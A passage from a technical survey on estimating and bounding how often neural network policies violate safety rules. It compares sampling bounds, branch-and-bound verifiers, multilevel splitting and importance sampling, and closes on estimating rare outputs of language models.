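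Unlike the sound methods above, RoMA relies on an assumption about the network's scores. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes this robustness test for AI regulation. RoMA samples small changes to an input and records the highest score of any wrong answer for each. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and transforms them if they don't. The fitted curve gives the probability that a score crosses the failure threshold, even if none of the sampled scores did. This can require far fewer samples when failures are rare, but the answer depends on the far tail of the curve, where there is little or no data to check the fit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality assumption doesn't hold in every domain.

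A companion tool, gRoMA, averages RoMA's results over many inputs and bounds the error of the average using Hoeffding's inequality, which covers any values between 0 and 1, not just yes/no results. The bound doesn't account for errors in the individual results, so a poor fit to the normal distribution could still bias the average.

### Repeated estimates during training

A training run may need thousands of estimates. If each has 99% confidence, about ten in every 1,000 could be off by more than the tolerance, and the chance that all 1,000 are within it could be close to zero.

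The union bound gives a simple correction, since the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their individual probabilities. To have 99% confidence in all 1,000 estimates together, a trainer gives each one a failure probability of 0.01/1,000, or 0.00001. With a tolerance of one percentage point, Hoeffding's formula then requires about 61,000 samples per estimate instead of 26,500. This is only 2.3 times as many samples for a thousand times as many checks, because the required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of checks. For a million checks, each estimate would need about 96,000 samples.

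The union bound doesn't require the errors to be independent, and it can combine different kinds of error. The verifier in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* relies on a trained classifier of the policy's possible histories, so both the classifier and the sampling can make its result wrong. The paper allows two percentage points of error for each of the two statistical estimates, adds the classifier's measured error, and splits a total failure probability of 0.1% equally between the estimates. By Hoeffding's formula, the sampling part needs about 10,400 samples.

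Testing many boxes within one region requires more samples per box to keep the same overall confidence. Marzari and colleagues wanted 99.9% confidence that every box their program labeled safe was at least 99.5% safe. A single box would need 1,379 samples with no violations, and they calculated that 3,250 per box would be enough for up to 10,000 boxes. Their formula multiplies the confidence levels of independent samples instead of adding failure probabilities, but at these levels both methods give almost the same sample size.

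Joint confidence isn't always worth the extra samples. If the estimates only serve as a penalty on the training reward, a few bad ones among thousands should do little harm. Joint confidence matters more when a trainer uses the estimates to choose a policy. Suppose 1,000 saved policies all have a true violation rate of 5%, and the trainer estimates each rate from 1,000 samples. The lowest estimate will probably be around 3%, just by chance. The trainer could use a larger sample for every policy, but it takes fewer samples to pick the policy with the lowest estimate and test it once more on new samples. That final test needs no correction for the other 999 policies.

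If the number of checks isn't known in advance, the trainer can divide δ into ever smaller parts. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) analyses several ways of doing this. One gives check i a failure probability proportional to 1/i², scaled so that the total never exceeds δ, however long training lasts. With this method, a one-percentage-point tolerance and 99% overall confidence, the thousandth check would need about 98,000 samples.

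Kueffner and colleagues mainly study a different kind of repetition, in which a program keeps adding samples from one fixed distribution and recalculates the interval each time. Many programs stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough, but use a formula that is valid only for a sample size chosen beforehand. Kueffner and colleagues prove that standard intervals, including Hoeffding's and the exact binomial, are in some cases certain to miss the true value at some point if sampling continues forever. Budde and colleagues found that only two of the ten statistical model checkers they surveyed used a provably sound method by default when the user set the desired precision for a probability.

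A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value, so the program can stop sampling at any time. The best sequences take advantage of the large overlap in samples between successive estimates, whereas a union bound counts the risk of error at each estimate separately. In tests on decision processes with unknown probabilities, the resulting tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method, partly because of other improvements to the algorithm.

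Confidence sequences suit a long test of one finished policy. They are less useful during training, because each weight update changes the policy and the program can't combine old samples with new ones to estimate the new policy's violation rate. Each check is therefore a new experiment, and the union bound is the natural correction for repeated checks.

Each check also needs new samples. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the program chooses the inputs independently of the network it is testing. If the trainer keeps 1,000 inputs and penalises violations on them throughout training, the policy may learn to avoid violations on those inputs without learning to avoid them elsewhere. In the extreme case, it would avoid the forbidden action on all 1,000 and choose it everywhere else, giving an estimate of 0% and a true rate of almost 100%. The algorithm of Marchesini and colleagues avoids this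 by drawing new inputs for every estimate. Earlier estimates may have influenced the current weights, but the new inputs are independent of those weights, so the guarantee holds.

If a network passes Yu and colleagues' test, their program confirms the result on a new set of starting states and accepts the network only if it passes again. If the network fails the first test, the program enlarges the sample and retries, and after several failures the network needs more training. Repeated testing would give a bad network more chances to pass, but at a failure probability of 0.00001 per test, even 100 confirmation tests would have at most a 0.1% chance of passing any network that falls short of the target.

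### Changing the policy after the test

A sampled estimate goes out of date with the next weight update, and the old sample doesn't limit how much the violation rate can change. The usual remedy is to test again, but that may be dangerous on a real robot. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) instead limits how far the policy may change and calculates a bound on the new policy's violation rate before it runs.

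Their method concerns whole episodes, and its policies are stochastic, meaning that they give each action a probability. It starts with a base policy that is already fairly safe. The program runs this policy for N episodes and counts how many break the safety rule. If none do, the zero-violation formula gives an upper bound b on the probability that an episode is unsafe, and otherwise a binomial formula does. The trainer then chooses a number α ≥ 1 and requires that, in every state, the new policy's probability for each action is at most α times the base policy's. If an episode lasts at most T steps, the new policy breaks the rule with probability at most

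b·α^T.

The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state multiplied, for each step, by the probabilities of the chosen action and the environment's response. The environment is the same for both policies, so only the action probabilities change, each by a factor of at most α. An unsafe episode of T steps can therefore become at most α^T times as likely, and the same limit applies to the total probability of all unsafe episodes. Calculating this limit requires no model of the environment.

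The program enforces the limit by replacing the new policy's action distribution at each step with the closest one that satisfies the limit. This takes a few milliseconds on a desktop computer. The robot follows only these corrected distributions, including during training, so the bound holds throughout.

Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. They limited episodes to 21 steps, and about 10,000 episodes with the base policy gave b = 0.009. At α = 1.12, the bound was about 0.1 and the average successful episode was 2.1% shorter. At α = 1.25, the bound reached 1, which any policy satisfies. Yet 1,000 test episodes gave upper bounds on the violation probability of only about 0.025 throughout this range. For policies trained with the correction, the upper bound from testing was still about 0.025 at α = 100.

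The bound is so loose because it assumes that every step of every unsafe episode becomes α times as likely. It gets much looser as episodes get longer. The navigation tasks of Marchesini and colleagues allow up to 500 steps, and with the same b, even α = 1.01 would give a bound above 1. The method also doesn't apply to a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action, unless it chooses the same actions as the base policy. Any newly chosen action had probability zero under the base policy, so no finite α could account for the increase.

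*SafeAdapt* (2026) restricts the weights differently, by moving them back after each update into a set already certified as safe for an earlier task. This avoids the factor α^T, but the certified set may contain no policy that performs the new task well.

For step-wise properties like the robot's obstacle rule, testing again is usually the better choice, since a new batch of samples takes little compute and puts no robot at risk.

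## Sampled estimates compared with exact counts and proved bounds

### Agreement with ProVe

Marchesini and colleagues compared the accuracy and speed of ProVe and sampling in the same test. The table shows the average violation rates, in percent, over the ten navigation policies.

| Rule | ProVe | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in front | 81.48 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 81.17 |
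| Obstacle on the left | 73.9 | 73.5 | 73.63 | 73.65 |
| Obstacle on the right | 74.2 | 73.6 | 73.67 | 73.68 |
| Mean | 76.53 | 76.00 | 76.13 | 76.17 |

The paper gives the error as 0.69% with 100 samples and 0.47% with 10,000. These are relative errors, since the sampled means are 0.53 and 0.36 percentage points below ProVe's, and dividing those gaps by 76.53 gives the published figures.

These averages make sampling look more precise than it is for a single policy, because training uses one estimate at a time, not the mean of 30. For a policy that fails on about three quarters of the region, an estimate from 100 samples is typically off by about four percentage points.

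Sampling error can explain the gap at 100 samples but not at 10,000. Each overall mean combines 30 estimates, one for each combination of policy and rule. With m samples per estimate, its standard deviation is at most √(0.765 × 0.235/(30m)), the value when all 30 true rates are equal. That is 0.77 points for m = 100, 0.24 for m = 1,000 and 0.08 for m = 10,000. The gap at 10,000 samples is 0.36 points, more than four standard deviations. All nine sampled values for the individual rules are also below ProVe's. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of this would be 1 in 512.

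The sampled values also agree with each other more closely than expected. For each rule, the averages from 100 and 10,000 samples differ by less than 0.2 points, although an average over ten policies with 100 samples each should vary by more than a point. Marchesini and colleagues probably averaged several draws per policy. If so, the sampling error is even smaller than calculated above, and chance is even less likely to explain the gap.

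A correctly sampled estimate has no systematic error, so the difference more likely comes from ProVe. ProVe halves boxes until it reaches its resolution, which may leave some boxes on the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs undecided. Corsi and colleagues define the violation rate as the volume of the violating boxes divided by the volume of the whole region. This counts undecided boxes as safe, which would make ProVe's rates too low. But ProVe's rates are higher than the sampled ones, so the program may have handled these boxes differently in the 2023 comparison. If it counted them as unsafe and half of their volume was safe, undecided boxes filling 0.7% of the region would explain the gap. Leaving them out of the total would also raise the rate, because most of the remaining volume is unsafe. Both explanations are conjectures.

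A gap of 0.36 points hardly matters for a training penalty. However, the comparison covers only policies with very high violation rates, and the relative errors would be larger for safer ones. For a policy that fails on 5% of the region, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, or almost half the true rate.

### CountingProVe and random halving

CountingProVe is the faster, randomised alternative that Marzari and colleagues proposed alongside their exact counter. It reduces the region to one small box, counts the violations there exactly and scales the result up. A single run works as follows:

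1. The program tries to count the violations in the current box exactly, with a time limit of a fraction of a second.
2. If time runs out, it samples inputs from the box, picks out the violations and finds their median along one coordinate. It cuts the box there, so that about half of the sampled violations lie on each side.
3. It chooses one side at random, with equal probability, and discards the other.
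4. It repeats this until an exact count succeeds. If this took s cuts, it multiplies the violating volume in the last box by 2^s and divides by the volume of the original region.
5. It multiplies the result by 2^(−β), where β is a small positive number. This makes the estimate deliberately low.

The program performs t such runs and keeps the smallest result as a lower bound on the violation rate.

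A one-dimensional example shows why scaling up works. Suppose inputs range from 0 to 1 and the network fails on every input below 0.2, so the true rate is 20%. A cut at the median violation, 0.1, leaves a violating length of 0.1 on each side, and doubling it gives 20% whichever side the program keeps. If a poor sample puts the cut at 0.05 instead, doubling gives 10% for the left side and 30% for the right. Both estimates are wrong, but their average is still 20%.

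The same holds for any sequence of cuts. Each violating input has a one-half chance of surviving each cut, wherever the cut falls, so it survives all s cuts with probability 2^(−s). Multiplying by 2^s cancels this factor, and the scaled-up result therefore has a mean of exactly p. After step 5 the mean is 2^(−β)·p. Markov's inequality then shows that a single run exceeds p with probability at most 2^(−β). The smallest of t independent results is too high only if all of them are, so the lower bound is correct with probability at least

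1 − 2^(−βt).

Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, which makes the failure probability at most 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. To get an upper bound, the program repeats the procedure with safe inputs in place of violations and subtracts the resulting lower bound on the safe rate from 100%. The paper gives the whole interval the same confidence of at least 99%, but either end could be wrong, so the union bound guarantees only about 98.4% for both together.

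Every interval contained the exact rate where one was available. The three two-input networks had violation rates of 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05%, and their intervals were 19.7–22.6%, 54.13–57.5% and 66.21–69.1%, respectively. Networks with five inputs took about two hours each, and one with ten inputs took five hours. On 34 ACAS Xu networks, the intervals for property 2 averaged 2.83 percentage points wide.

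Better cuts make the interval narrower, but only up to a point. The deliberate reduction in step 5 pulls the lower end down to about 2^(−β)·p and pushes the upper end up to about 1 − 2^(−β)·(1 − p). The difference is 1 − 2^(−β), whatever the true rate. The published tests on the network with a rate of 55.22% fit this well:

| β | Runs t | Width from the reduction alone | Actual interval | Actual width | Time |
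|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 1.4 points | 54.13–57.5% | 3.4 points | 34 min |
| 0.1 | 70 | 6.7 points | 51.36–59.17% | 7.8 points | 8 min |
| 1.5 | 5 | 64.6 points | 19.39–84.35% | 65.0 points | 32 s |

With perfect cuts, reducing the width to 0.1 points at the same confidence would take about 4,850 runs. At the speed of the ACAS Xu experiments, that is more than two days per network.

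The quality of the cuts depends on the number of samples in step 2. The interval was 13.8 points wide with 500,000 samples and 2.2 points wide with 5 million. CountingProVe used 3 million for the ACAS Xu networks. At the first cut of each run, those samples come from the whole region, so they could also serve as a sampled estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, 3 million samples give an error of at most 0.1 points with 99% confidence. The samples from the first cut of the first run would therefore give a much narrower interval than the one CountingProVe returns hours later.

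All five tested networks satisfy property 3 of ACAS Xu. CountingProVe took about three and a half hours per network to produce upper bounds on their violation rates, which ranged from 2.26% to 2.88%. By the zero-violation bound, 202 samples with no violations are enough to show with 99% confidence that a network's violation rate is below 2.26%.

CountingProVe was a major improvement on an exact count that could not finish in 24 hours, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the cuts. But the guarantee is probabilistic, and the program doesn't show where the unsafe inputs are. It has no clear advantage over ordinary sampling for estimating the violation rate of a box-shaped region.

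### ε-ProVe and the location of safe regions

A violation rate doesn't show where a network is safe. ε-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues introduced later in 2023, returns a list of boxes in which the network is almost entirely safe. It splits the region much as ProVe does but replaces guaranteed output ranges with samples:

1. The program adds an output to the network that is negative exactly when an input is a violation.
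2. It takes a box, draws 3,500 random inputs from it and records the smallest and largest values of this output.
3. If the smallest value is zero or more, it labels the box safe. If the largest is negative, it labels the box unsafe.
4. Otherwise it splits the box and tests both parts.
5. It stops splitting when boxes reach a minimum size. Boxes that are still undecided don't count as safe.

Step 2 takes much less computation than finding guaranteed ranges, but the sampled range is usually too narrow because the most extreme outputs may lie between the samples. The method can therefore label a box "safe" even when the box contains a small region of violations.

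The method's first guarantee, based on Wilks's result, limits the size of such pockets. With 99.9% confidence, every box labelled safe is at least 99.5% safe. Marzari and colleagues correct for multiple boxes using the number the program returns, but the correction should count every box the program tests, since each test could mislabel a box. With 3,500 samples per box, the guarantee holds for up to about 41,000 tests.

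The paper also uses ProVe to check the guarantee on the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe for one two-input network. ProVe found violations in two of them, at rates of 0.031% and 0.049%. The paper compares these rates with a limit of 0.05%, but a box that is 99.5% safe can contain up to 0.5% violations, so both boxes passed by a wider margin than the paper suggests.

The second guarantee concerns coverage, meaning how much of the truly safe area the program finds. Scale each of the d inputs to run from 0 to 1, and let h be the side length of the smallest box the program may return. Suppose the safe area can be divided into boxes whose sides are all at least kh long. The boxes labelled safe then cover at least

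((k − 2)/k)^d

of the safe area, with the same confidence. The program's smallest boxes form a grid of width h, and a safe box that doesn't line up with the grid can lose up to one grid width at each end of each side. This is where the 2 in the formula comes from.

The coverage guarantee requires the minimum safe share in each box, R, to be greater than 1 − h^d. This condition prevents the program from overlooking small safe areas. Without it, the samples could all miss a safe grid cell that fills only a tiny part of a large, otherwise unsafe box, and the program would label the whole box unsafe.

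The experiments don't meet this condition. Since R was 99.5%, the smallest permitted box would have to fill more than 0.5% of the region. Fewer than 200 boxes of that size fit into a region without overlapping, but ε-ProVe returned at least 251 boxes for each two-input network and 2,462 for one ACAS Xu network. Halving a region 18 times, the most the program allowed, leaves boxes that fill only 0.0004% of it, so R would have to exceed 99.9996%. Even with only one box to test, this would take about 1.8 million samples instead of 3,500.

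Allowing only larger boxes wouldn't help on ACAS Xu. With five inputs and R = 99.5%, h would have to be greater than 0.346. The formula gives a positive result only if k is at least 3, which would require safe boxes with sides longer than the region. Guaranteeing 90% coverage with five inputs would take k = 96 and about 56 billion samples per box. The coverage theorem therefore has little practical use except for networks with very few inputs.

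In practice, ε-ProVe found nearly all of the safe region. For a two-input network whose exact safe rate was 79.1%, it found 78.50% of the region safe in 0.4 seconds, while the exact count took nearly four hours. Across all the benchmarks, its safe rate averaged 1.27% lower, in relative terms, than the exact or sampled rate. For two navigation networks with 22 inputs, the shortfalls were 4.24% and 5.33%, and the runs took 61 and 76 seconds.

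The best splitting rule uses the samples to find the cut that most cleanly separates safe inputs from violations. On one ACAS Xu network, it produced 2,462 safe boxes in 26.9 seconds, while splitting on a randomly chosen coordinate produced 22,853 boxes in more than four minutes.

### Three methods on one network

Marzari and colleagues tested CountingProVe, ε-ProVe and ordinary sampling on many of the same ACAS Xu networks. The table compares the results for network 2.1 on property 2. The two papers used different computers.

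| Method | Published result | What it implies for the violation rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountingProVe | Violation rate of 0.45–5.01% | 0.45–5.01% | 246 min |
| ε-ProVe | 97.47% of the region labelled safe | At most about 3.0%, with 99.9% confidence | 26.9 s |
| 1 million plain samples | 99.25% safe | 0.75%, with an error of about 0.02 points at 99% confidence | 0.6 s |

The upper limit for ε-ProVe assumes the worst case, in which every box labelled safe contains 0.5% violations and everything outside those boxes is unsafe. Testing the 2,462 safe boxes alone took about 8.6 million samples. Ordinary sampling needed far fewer because it estimates a single number and doesn't have to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe regions.

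The three results are consistent. On all 33 networks the papers share for this property, the plain estimate lies inside CountingProVe's interval and closer to the lower end, as expected from the deliberate reduction. When violations are rare, reducing the violation rate by 1.4% hardly changes it, but reducing a safe rate of nearly 100% by the same proportion raises the upper end by about 1.4 percentage points.

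Knowing where violations occur can be worth the extra computation time. A trainer could collect more training data from the unsafe boxes, or a controller could check whether the current input lies in one of them. Corsi and colleagues considered such a controller for a robot arm, using ProVe's list of unsafe boxes. When the violation rate was low, searching the list took less than 0.01 seconds, roughly the time the arm needs for one movement step. At a violation rate of about 12%, the search took about a second, which was too slow.

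A list from ε-ProVe would give weaker protection than one from ProVe because its safe boxes can still contain violations. It also wouldn't provide a better violation rate for a training penalty, which uses only that rate.

Neither ε-ProVe nor a plain sample with no violations can prove that a network is completely safe. For ACAS Xu network 3.3, ε-ProVe labelled the whole region safe and a million plain samples contained no violation. A separate yes/no verifier, VeriNet, then proved that the property holds. CountingProVe's interval for the same network was 0–2.54%.

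### Bounds that hold with certainty

Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, argue that sampling can miss very low violation rates and may therefore be unsuitable for some safety-critical robots. Their exact counter, ProVe_SLR, speeds up ProVe by replacing its plain interval arithmetic with linear bounds, so it needs fewer splits to classify each part of the input region as safe or unsafe. It must still classify every part before it can return an exact rate.

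Many safety decisions don't require the exact violation rate. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes a program called PV that keeps proved lower and upper bounds on a probability and narrows them until they answer the user's question. If the question is whether the violation rate is below 5%, for example, PV can stop as soon as the upper bound falls below 5%.

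Like the method of Li and colleagues, PV adds up the probabilities of proven boxes, then works on the most probable undecided ones. It handles many boxes at once and uses quick interval calculations rather than samples to predict which cut will help most.

Unlike the intervals from CountingProVe, these bounds have no chance of being wrong, except through rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which Boetius and colleagues leave for later work. They also prove that PV eventually reaches an answer under mild conditions, mainly that the true value doesn't lie exactly on the threshold.

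PV was much faster than earlier tools with the same kind of guarantee. In a study of how reliably ACAS Xu networks keep their decisions under random input changes, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner. Boetius and colleagues also report that PV compares favourably with ProVe_SLR and even with ε-ProVe. PV is still too slow for a training penalty that needs thousands of new rates, but well suited to checking a few finished policies against a fixed limit.

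Computing narrow bounds is harder than answering a threshold question. The wide gaps that Li and colleagues reported on ACAS Xu were still smaller than those of ProbStar, a competing tool, on every network compared, and running times were similar. All the tools ignored pieces smaller than 10⁻⁵. A thousand such pieces, if they remain unproven, can widen the gap by up to one percentage point.

All these methods split the input region, which works best when there are few inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) instead splits on whether a hidden unit is on or off, as α,β-CROWN can. For each resulting case, the output bounds and the conditions on the units give a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a safe output. *BaB-prob* adds these up over all cases and keeps splitting the case with the widest gap between its bounds.

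The two approaches suit different networks. Wang and Tsiotras tested them on benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition, adding random noise to one input at a time. Each tool had 120 seconds to decide whether the network's output stayed correct with at least 95% probability. The table shows the share of problems each tool decided, using the better of two BaB-prob versions.

| Benchmark | Number of inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
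|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Small control networks | 2–5 | 92% | 100% |
| safeNLP | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

BaB-prob has a substantial advantage on networks with many inputs, but the problems used to measure it concern noise around a single input point. The results don't show how well the method would work for a rule as broad as the robot's.

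The probabilities can also be hard to compute. The probability that a random input falls in a box is usually easy to calculate by multiplying the probabilities for the separate coordinates. But conditions on hidden units produce regions with many slanted sides, for which there is usually no such shortcut. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated these probabilities by random sampling in their experiments, with more than 99.99% confidence in the final answer for nearly all problems. BaB-prob is sound in theory, but when the probabilities are sampled, its answers are statistical too.

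Plain sampling can answer some of the same questions with very little work. If the network's output is correct for each of 180 random inputs, the zero-violation bound gives 99.99% confidence that it is correct with at least 95% probability. More samples are needed if some outputs are wrong, especially when the true probability is close to 95%.

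## Violations too rare for plain sampling

### Relative error

When violations are rare, what matters is the error relative to the violation rate. Dividing the standard deviation of a sampled estimate, √(p(1 − p)/m), by p gives

√((1 − p)/(pm)).

When the violation rate p is small, the relative error of an estimate from m samples is about 1/√(pm), where pm is the expected number of violations. Samples without violations add almost no precision, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 violations. At a rate of one in a million, finding that many takes about 100 million samples.

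| Violation rate p | Chance that 100 samples give zero | Chance that 10,000 samples give zero | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 900 |
| 1% | 37% | almost 0 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.005% | about 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 37% | about 1 million |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99% | about 100 million |

Plain sampling on ACAS Xu took 0.6 seconds for a million inputs, so 100 million would take about a minute. That is practical for one finished policy, but 1,000 such estimates during a training run would take almost 17 hours.

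Smaller samples cause a different problem in training. Suppose a policy's violation rate has fallen to 0.1% and each penalty uses 100 samples. About 90% of the estimates are then zero, and the rest are at least 1%, ten times the true rate. The estimates are still right on average, but nine times out of ten the policy pays nothing for the violations that remain. (By the zero-violation bound, a clean sample of 100 shows only that the rate is below 4.5%, with 99% confidence.)

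A sample of 10,000 would almost always contain a violation at this rate, but it wouldn't fully restore the training signal. The average penalty is proportional to the violation rate p, so it shrinks as the policy improves, while the reward for a short path past an obstacle stays the same. Once the rate falls to 0.001%, even 10,000 samples contain no violations 90% of the time.

### Multilevel splitting

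Plain sampling throws away useful information, because it records a near miss and a perfectly safe input as the same zero. Multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues adapted from particle physics and statistics to neural networks, uses the size of the safety margin instead, which is zero or less for a violation. The program works towards zero in stages:

1. It draws n random inputs from the region and computes their margins.
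2. It finds the level that the lowest tenth of the margins fall at or below. The probability of a margin this low is about 0.1.
3. It discards the other 90% of the inputs and copies the survivors at random until there are n inputs again.
4. It moves the copies apart. Each copy takes a small random step, but only if the new point is still in the region and its margin is still at or below the level. The program repeats this many times.
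5. It finds the lowest tenth of the new margins, which sets the next level, and continues until the level reaches zero.
6. It multiplies the fractions from all the stages.

The last step works because a violation's margin is at or below every level. If the levels are L₁ > L₂ > … > 0, the violation rate is the probability that the margin is at or below L₁, times the probability that it is at or below L₂ given that it is at or below L₁, and so on. Each factor is easy to estimate because no event is rare given the previous one.

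A violation rate of one in a million can be split into six levels, each contributing a factor of 0.1. With 1,000 inputs per level, the squared relative error of each factor is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the samples are independent, the squared errors approximately add up, so the relative error of the product is √(6 × 0.009), or about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million inputs for the same precision. With the same total of 6,000 inputs, it would have a 0.6% chance of finding any violation.

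Comparing 6,000 with 18.5 million overstates splitting's advantage, however, because every random step in stage 4 also requires a run of the network. With 1,000 steps per copy, the five rounds of moves take 5 million runs, and plain sampling takes less than four times as many. The advantage grows quickly for rarer violations. At a rate of 10⁻¹², splitting would need about 11 million runs for a relative error of 33%, and plain sampling would need about 9 trillion.

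Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 properties of this network, of which 172 were violated. Splitting, with 10,000 inputs per level and 1,000 steps per copy, found violations of all 172 and estimated a violation rate of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed 8 of the 172, so the violation rates for those 8 were probably below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A typical run took 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling.

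They also tracked the violation rate of an image classifier during training that made it resistant to changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For changes of up to 0.3, the violation rate began to rise after about 20 epochs, so training against small changes eventually made the network worse at handling large ones.

Three seconds per estimate would still add 50 minutes to a training run with 1,000 estimates. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) reduces the computation with a variant that keeps as few as two inputs. At each step, it discards only the input with the largest margin and replaces it with a moved copy of a survivor. If no violation has turned up after a set number of steps, the program accepts that the network's violation rate is below a chosen limit. With two inputs, a limit of 10⁻³⁰ and 99%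 confidence, this takes at most 167 steps. At 40 moves per step, that is fewer than 7,000 runs of the network. The total is this small because the number of steps grows with the logarithm of 1/limit. Plain sampling would need more than 10³⁰ inputs, with no violations among them, to support the same conclusion.

### How splitting misses an unsafe region

Splitting moves samples towards smaller margins, which sometimes leads them away from violations. Suppose the only violations lie in a pocket that fills a millionth of the region and is surrounded by large margins, while elsewhere the margin falls gradually towards 0.1 but never reaches zero. There is a 99% chance that none of the first 10,000 inputs lands in the pocket. If none does, the surviving samples gather where the margin is close to 0.1, and their steps are too small to cross the safe inputs between there and the pocket. The estimate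 shrinks at every level until the program stops and returns zero.

In the other 1% of runs, one input lands in the pocket and the program multiplies its copies, ending with an estimate of about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. The average over many runs is still one in a million, so the method is unbiased in this example, but almost every run makes the network look much safer than it is. Getting the same answer from a few repeated runs would therefore be little evidence that it is correct.

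This may have happened on ACAS Xu. Tit and colleagues compared their 2021 method with the verifier ERAN on 225 combinations of network and property, using a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰. The two agreed on 210. The sampling method settled six cases on which ERAN gave no answer, but it also accepted nine networks that ERAN did not certify, which the paper counts as errors. The paper attributes these errors to a limit that was not low enough. That seems unlikely, because in five dimensions a cube-shaped pocket with a relative volume of 10⁻⁵⁰ would have sides 10⁻¹⁰ of the region's width, finer than ordinary 32-bit numbers can resolve. More probably, two inputs with 40 moves per step never reached the unsafe part. The method's confidence level assumes that each replacement is independent of the survivors, which is only approximately true after a limited number of moves.

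The main improvement since then is in how the samples move. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) replaced undirected random steps with steps that follow the gradient of the margin, which a neural network provides with little extra computation. It also replaced the hard levels with a smooth weighting that gradually gives more weight to low margins. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the 2018 method needed at least 500 moves per level before its average estimate matched a computationally intensive reference, while the new method needed 10. With fewer moves, the older method's estimates were too low. On ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, the older method returned zero even with large settings, while the gradient-based methods found a positive rate.

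Gradients help samples move down a slope, so they should reduce errors caused by samples moving too slowly. They help much less in finding an unsafe pocket that no slope leads to. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss very small unsafe sets, and they recommend it for inputs that arise by chance rather than those an adversary chooses.

### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

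Finding one violation is much easier than measuring how common violations are. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, using two simulated agents. One drove a car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body with 21 joints and failed if it fell over. The failure rates are per episode, not per decision.

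After 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, which was too rarely to train a second network to predict its failures. Uesato and colleagues instead trained that network on failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. The network predicted the chance of failure from an episode's starting conditions. To find a failure, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

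To estimate the failure rate, the program used importance sampling, which samples dangerous cases more often and gives each one less weight. For example, suppose a policy's violation rate is 0.1% and all its violations lie in a part that fills 1% of the region. If a program takes half of its 1,000 samples from that part and half from the rest, it should find about 50 violations. Because it sampled that part 50 times too often, each violation counts as only 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is then 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%, the true rate, with a relative error of about 14%. Plain sampling with 1,000 inputs would have a relative error of 100%.

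The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Task | Agent | Random testing | Guided testing | Median or overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate | Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
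| Estimate the rate | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The gains are much smaller for estimation than for search. A search can stop at the first failure it finds, but an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion. If the program in the example above took all its samples from the dangerous 1%, it would find violations quickly but miss any elsewhere. Even if it sampled the rest occasionally, most runs would miss those violations, and a run that found one would give it a very large weight.

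Guided estimates were also better for choosing among policies. Of 50 humanoid policies saved during training, 36 never failed in random testing, so random testing could not rank them. The policy chosen with guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing.

The approach depends on the final agent failing in roughly the same situations as its weaker predecessors. This held well enough in these two simulations, but it is a risky assumption for violation rates because Corsi and colleagues saw violations move from one part of a grid to another late in training. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those conditions but still failed on others.

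### Rare outputs of language models

Language models pose the same statistical problem on a larger scale, since a model that answers billions of requests will produce some outputs that ordinary tests miss. Researchers have studied two probabilities. The first, which is close to a violation rate, concerns random inputs to a model that always chooses its highest-scoring output. The second concerns the random answers a model gives to one fixed request.

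Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a small model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of one) when its input came from one of eight random distributions. The later benchmark tests cover probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. One group of methods searches for inputs that trigger the token and uses importance sampling to correct for the search. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), extrapolates from activations, the numbers the network computes just before its output. It splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder, so a thousand real activations give a million artificial ones.

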